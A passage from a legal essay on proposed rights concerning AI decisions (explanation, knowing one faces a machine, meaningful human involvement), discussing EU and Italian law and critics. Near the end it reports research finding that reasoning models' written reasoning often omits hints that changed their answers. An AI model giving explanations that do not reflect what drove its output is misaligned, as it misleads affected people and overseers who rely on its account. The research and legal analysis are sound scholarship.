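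Article 14 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote on EU laws, adopted the part on AI on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). That text postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and wasn't postponed, but the rules that define high-risk systems were, so Article 86 will probably have little practical use before the end of 2027.

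### Italian and French law

Italian judges reached similar conclusions before the AI Act existed. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on an algorithm that had assigned teachers to posts, sometimes far from home and without regard to their preferences. It allowed public offices to use algorithms, provided that people could know how they work and judges could fully review them. In December 2019 it added the human check that Simoncini calls non-exclusivity, and held that the supplier's commercial secrecy couldn't override the duty of transparency. Within the year, these rulings had largely established in case law what Casonato proposed for public offices, but they don't bind private companies.

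Law 132/2025, Italy's general statute on AI, has applied since October 2025 and goes further in particular fields. Patients have a right to know that AI is being used in their care, and the medical decision always rests with a doctor. Public offices may use AI only to support the person who remains responsible for the decision. Judges alone decide how to interpret the law, how to assess evidence and how to rule on a case. The statute sets no equivalent rule for private lenders, so the loan applicant still depends on EU law.

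France has had a narrower rule on medicine since its bioethics law of August 2021. A doctor who uses AI must ensure that the patient knows about it and learns how the result was interpreted. Casonato cites this as national recognition of the right to know about a machine. The rule protects patients whom Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't cover because only their doctor interacts with the program.

### The proposed change to Article 22

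The part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22(1) with a statement that solely automated decisions are allowed only under the existing exceptions. Since the Court already treats the article as a prohibition, this may change little. A more important proposed change would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

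This would remove the bank's main obstacle to using the contract exception. The bank could refuse the applicant by machine without asking for consent, even if loan officers were available to decide. Casonato's objection to careless consent would then matter much less, because the bank would seldom need consent. The applicant could still demand human intervention after the refusal, so the safeguards Casonato passed over in 2019 would become her main protection.

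The proposal would also let organisations reject some requests for access to personal data as abusive. The civil liberties group Liberties warns in *Tech & Rights*, an overview of its campaigns, that this would make access more difficult. It could also restrict the right to an explanation, since under *Dun & Bradstreet* that right derives from the right of access.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, and that talks with Parliament and the Commission come next. Two weeks before the agreement, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, had described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. In mid-November,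 Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still referred to the GDPR changes as planned. Article 22 therefore remains in force in its original wording, and the final text of the changes could differ from the Commission's proposal. But the EU can weaken Article 22 through ordinary legislation, which is a practical reason to want the right in a constitution.

| Right | Legal source | Remaining gap |
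|---|---|---|
| To an explanation | GDPR Article 15, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet*; AI Act Article 86 | The GDPR covers only solely automated decisions; Article 86 covers only listed high-risk uses and depends on postponed rules |
| To know whether one is dealing with a machine | AI Act Article 50; Law 132/2025 and French law in medicine | Article 50 requires no notice where the AI is obvious, and no account of what humans did |
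| To a significant human part | GDPR Article 22; AI Act Article 14; Law 132/2025 | A private lender can often wait until the person asks for a human; Article 14 gives her no individual claim |

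## What do critics object, and how well does the proposal answer?

Two Italian lawyers, Luca Rinaldi and Vittoria Da Ros, discuss Casonato's proposals directly. Neither is hostile, and both have ties to Casonato, who supervised Rinaldi's doctoral thesis and edits the journal in which Da Ros published. The harsher criticism comes from American law professors, who criticize the GDPR and similar proposals in the United States. They weren't responding to Casonato, so any reply on his behalf has to draw on things he wrote for other purposes.

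### A right to refuse AI

Da Ros (2025), in *Il diritto di rifiutare l’intelligenza artificiale*, accepts Casonato's right to AI and thinks Italian law already contains it implicitly, but she is concerned about the duty that comes with it. If a patient has a right to a diagnosis improved by AI, a doctor has to use AI, perhaps against his or her convictions. Da Ros cites a 2018 ruling in which an Ontario judge objected to a lawyer's charges for legal research and remarked that AI would have "significantly reduced" the preparation time. She infers that clients have a right to AI-assisted work and lawyers have a duty to provide it. A remark about costs is thin support for that inference, but it suggests how such a duty could arise without legislation.

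She therefore wants a right to refuse AI, similar to the conscientious objection that Italian law allows for military service, abortion and animal experiments. Her reasons are the environmental impact of data centres and the risks that algorithmic medicine will make patients feel like statistics and that people who delegate their thinking will lose the habit of it. The environmental impact is a weak reason to refuse a particular diagnosis. Da Ros cites a figure of 0.43 watt-hours for one query to GPT-4o, about as much as a ten-watt bulb uses in two and a half minutes. The worry about care is a stronger reason because it concerns the patient being treated.

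Da Ros argues that a doctor's refusal to use AI wouldn't damage the patient's right to health, since the doctor would still treat the patient by ordinary methods. This is hard to reconcile with the right to AI that she has just accepted, because Casonato proposes it for fields where AI outperforms people and the ordinary methods are therefore worse. Italy's abortion law suggests a solution, since it lets individual doctors object but requires the hospital to provide the procedure anyway. Similarly, if the clinic owes the patient the software, one dermatologist can refuse to use it and a colleague can step in. Casonato doesn't say who owes the duty, and Da Ros's argument is a good reason for him to specify it.

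Rinaldi's thesis (2023), *L’intelligenza artificiale come nuova frontiera dei diritti fondamentali*, develops Casonato's three rights of 2019 and applies them to public offices, courts and medicine, including decisions about who receives scarce treatment. The thesis comes from Casonato's own circle, so it isn't independent support. But it reopens the question of whether a right to an explanation is technically possible, which Casonato had treated as settled in a single sentence, and it treats transparency as one interest to weigh against others. Rinaldi also argues that existing rights can hardly cover the situations AI creates. Six months after Rinaldi defended the thesis, Casonato gave the talk in which he moved two of the three rights into his group of old rights that need adapting.

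### Whether the catalogue needs more rights

That reclassification invites the objection that the new rights are unnecessary. If informed consent and the duty to give reasons can provide the same protection, a longer list may only weaken each right on it.

In Italy this argument is about how to read Article 2 of the Constitution, which guarantees the "inviolable rights" of the person without listing them. Augusto Barbera read it in the 1970s as an open clause that lets judges recognise rights the text doesn't mention. Alessandro Pace answered that it refers only to the rights set out in later articles. In his view, a judge who discovers a new right also imposes a new duty on somebody, and that choice belongs to Parliament. Da Ros sides with Barbera, although her point about the duty behind the right to AI illustrates Pace's concern.

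The Constitutional Court has mostly sided with the open reading in practice. In 1987, for example, it placed sexual freedom among the inviolable rights of Article 2. Casonato's method of building rights by interpretation is therefore orthodox in Italy. Judges may recognise new rights, but that does not show they should recognise the ones he proposes.

"Neurorights", which would protect people's minds from technology that can read or alter brain activity, prompted a similar dispute. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed such rights in 2017, and Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2022 the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz objected that the best-known list of neurorights had little grounding in legal scholarship and added to the inflation of human rights. He wanted lawyers to develop neglected rights such as freedom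 of thought instead. Some of this criticism applies to Casonato. His right to discontinuity, for instance, looks like freedom of thought applied to recommendation software.

One way to answer the charge of rights inflation is to set conditions that new rights must meet. In 1986 the UN General Assembly asked that new human rights be fundamental, precise enough to create identifiable and practicable obligations, and able to attract broad international support. It wrote these guidelines for international agreements, but they are sensible for national constitutions too. Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, has argued that international law should recognize a right to a human decision.

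That right does well on international support. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of it, though many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which commit a government to little. The right does worse on precision, because Casonato leaves "significant" undefined. The right to know that one is dealing with a machine is precise enough for any court to apply, and the right to an explanation became so when the Court of Justice spelled out what a company must disclose. The rights to discontinuity and to a human environment fail the test as they stand, and Casonato would probably do better to present them as policy aims.

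### Accurate decisions or human ones

A person refused bail or welfare may care more about whether the decision was right than about who made it. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most careful case for this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines four possible justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the affected person's interests in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason about individuals, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

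Huq argues that machines will often make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do. He cites research on domestic violence cases suggesting that an algorithm could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent. He also cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and found far fewer bad pipes once people made the choices instead.

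Huq distrusts appeals to dignity, which Casonato uses to support the right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. He cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court justices' opinions. A machine may even be better for dignity, since a welfare claimant might prefer a program to an official who looks down on her. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, meaning a decision from a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

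Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses this conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He expects people may come to demand machine decisions from government, and notes that customers who use eBay's automated dispute system are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes furthest: she wants a right to demand AI and a duty to use it where it outperforms people, and in some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. Her precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly as close as a thousand feet apart vertically if the autopilot is in control.

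Lobel's right resembles Casonato's right to AI, but without the human he insists on. They therefore disagree about whether adding a person to a good machine improves the decision, which is largely an empirical question.

The best-known evidence for algorithmic decisions is the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that an algorithm could sharply reduce either crime or jailing. Crime here means failure to appear in court, the only risk New York law then allowed judges to consider when setting bail. Because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers estimated it from similar defendants who did go free, and checked the result by comparing strict and lenient judges. The methods are reasonable, but a judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the data left out.

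For Casonato, the study's most important limit is that it compares judges alone with an algorithm alone, whereas he wants the two to work together. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) has the same limit. It repeated an experiment in which lay people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did, and got almost the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told straight away whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such feedback either.

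Evidence on decisions made jointly by humans and machines is mixed. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a program that helped pathologists distinguish types of liver cancer. The program was usually right, but it didn't make every pathologist more accurate. The pathologists did better when its prediction was correct and worse when it was wrong. So Casonato can't assume that the human will catch the machine's errors, because a wrong prediction can also lead the human to abandon a correct answer.

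Casonato's reply is stronger for decisions that involve more than prediction. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the case for replacing flawed humans overlooks the emotional and moral considerations involved in judging people. Huq largely agrees. He excludes decisions with an ethical element, which include much of what courts do. He also discusses only the state, so his argument doesn't apply to private banks. The ban on full replacement that Casonato proposed in 2019 covers important decisions that require discretion. He and Huq therefore disagree mainly about frequent, consequential predictions by public bodies, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Langford (2020) asks critics of automation to weigh human failure against machine failure, and Casonato hasn't really done this for such predictions.

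Huq's argument about power is more awkward for Casonato, who wants constitutional rank for these rights because a few companies hold so much power. Huq shares the worry but doubts that an individual right would help. Scattered people would have to use their rights together to shift the balance of power, and half a century of procedural rights in American criminal justice suggests that a powerful party will find another way to get what it wants. Casonato makes much the same complaint about consent, a right that companies turned into a formality. His best answer is that he would also use Article 41 of the Italian Constitution to restrict what companies may do, whether or not anyone sues.

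Lobel also opposes a general right to know that one is dealing with AI. She thinks a notice can make people distrust a system that would serve them better, and she cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. This is a real drawback, but Casonato's main reasons for the notice aren't about accuracy. A patient who confides in a chatbot because she believes a nurse is listening is mistaken about something that matters to her, even if the advice is excellent. A clinic worried about irrational distrust could publish the program's error rate beside the notice.

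### The right to the hero

Casonato raises one of the most serious objections himself, warning in his 2023 paper that human oversight may become "merely a formal and fictitious element". Few officials can interpret the output of a system that its own designers don't understand, and, as Simoncini also argues, departing from that output is risky and takes effort. People then follow the machine and stop feeling responsible, which Casonato calls the "effet moutonnier", or sheep effect, a phrase he borrows from the French jurist Antoine Garapon. He writes that the right to a human in the loop is therefore, paradoxically, a "right to the hero", because resisting this effect would take both expertise and courage.

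Some people do check automated results carefully. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. But a right offers little protection if it works only when someone is unusually conscientious.

Huq's analysis makes the difficulty worse. People choose the data and design the system, so every machine decision already has some human element. He concludes that a right to a human decision is meaningful only if a person steps in after the machine has classified someone, which is also when the pressure to agree with the machine is greatest. In 2020 he wrote that there was no strong evidence that people trust machine-learning systems too much, but the drop in the pathologists' accuracy when the program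 erred is some evidence that they do.

Officials don't always follow the machine, however, and their departures from it can be a problem too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reports an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants that gave the offence, criminal record and social background. Some judges also saw an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. Among judges who didn't see the estimate, the probability of a jail sentence was 59.5 per cent for affluent defendants and 45.8 per cent for poorer ones. Among those who did, it was 44.4 and 61.2 per cent respectively. The judges seem to have used the estimate differently depending on who the defendant was, rather than simply following it. The cases were invented, so real sentencing may differ, but the experiment undermines the hope that having a human involved is enough to correct for bias.

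Casonato answered in 2023 that the AI Act would strengthen the overseer's position. The Act requires overseers to be competent and to have authority, which addresses expertise and permission. It does less to reduce the personal risk, because an official with full authority to overrule the machine still gets the blame if she overrules it wrongly.

Simoncini's test, which requires the human to give her own reasons for following the algorithm, is more promising here than Casonato's own answer. If an official has to write reasons whether she agrees or disagrees, agreeing no longer saves her work. An office could also make her record a view before she sees the output, which would at least show whether she had one. Huq suggests frequent audits, which would suit the judges in the experiment because the disparity appears only across many cases. An official who has approved every one of a thousand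 recommendations should also have to explain why. These measures don't depend on exceptional officials, but they take time, and offices usually buy such systems to save time.

### Explanations that don't match the decision

A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation is false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

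Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may differ for current ones. A conventional credit-scoring program also writes no reasoning. But if a bank used a language model to assess the woman who applied for 5,000 euros, the bank could send her a fluent paragraph about her two short contracts when her postcode had decided the result, possibly without anyone there knowing.

Casonato doesn't let technical difficulty defeat the right to an explanation, so a bank can't escape it by saying it is unable to explain its decision. But the bank may still give a plausible explanation that it believes and that is wrong. The right therefore also needs to require that whoever gives the explanation has checked it against how the system behaves, a condition Casonato doesn't state.

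The Anthropic experiment suggests how to do that. The researchers changed the question and observed the result to find out what had influenced the answer, instead of relying on the model's own account. A bank can do the same by rerunning an application with one fact altered, as it might already do to comply with *Dun & Bradstreet*. But the bank has to think of testing the postcode, and several facts may matter only in combination. A program simple enough for people to follow, which Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, avoids these problems because its calculation serves as the explanation.

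Huq doubts that machines are more opaque than people, and Casonato's own 2020 article describes judges who decide first and find a respectable justification afterwards. That is a fair reason not to idealise human explanations, but it doesn't justify accepting false ones from machines. A bank can rerun its program with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, which it can't do with a loan officer.
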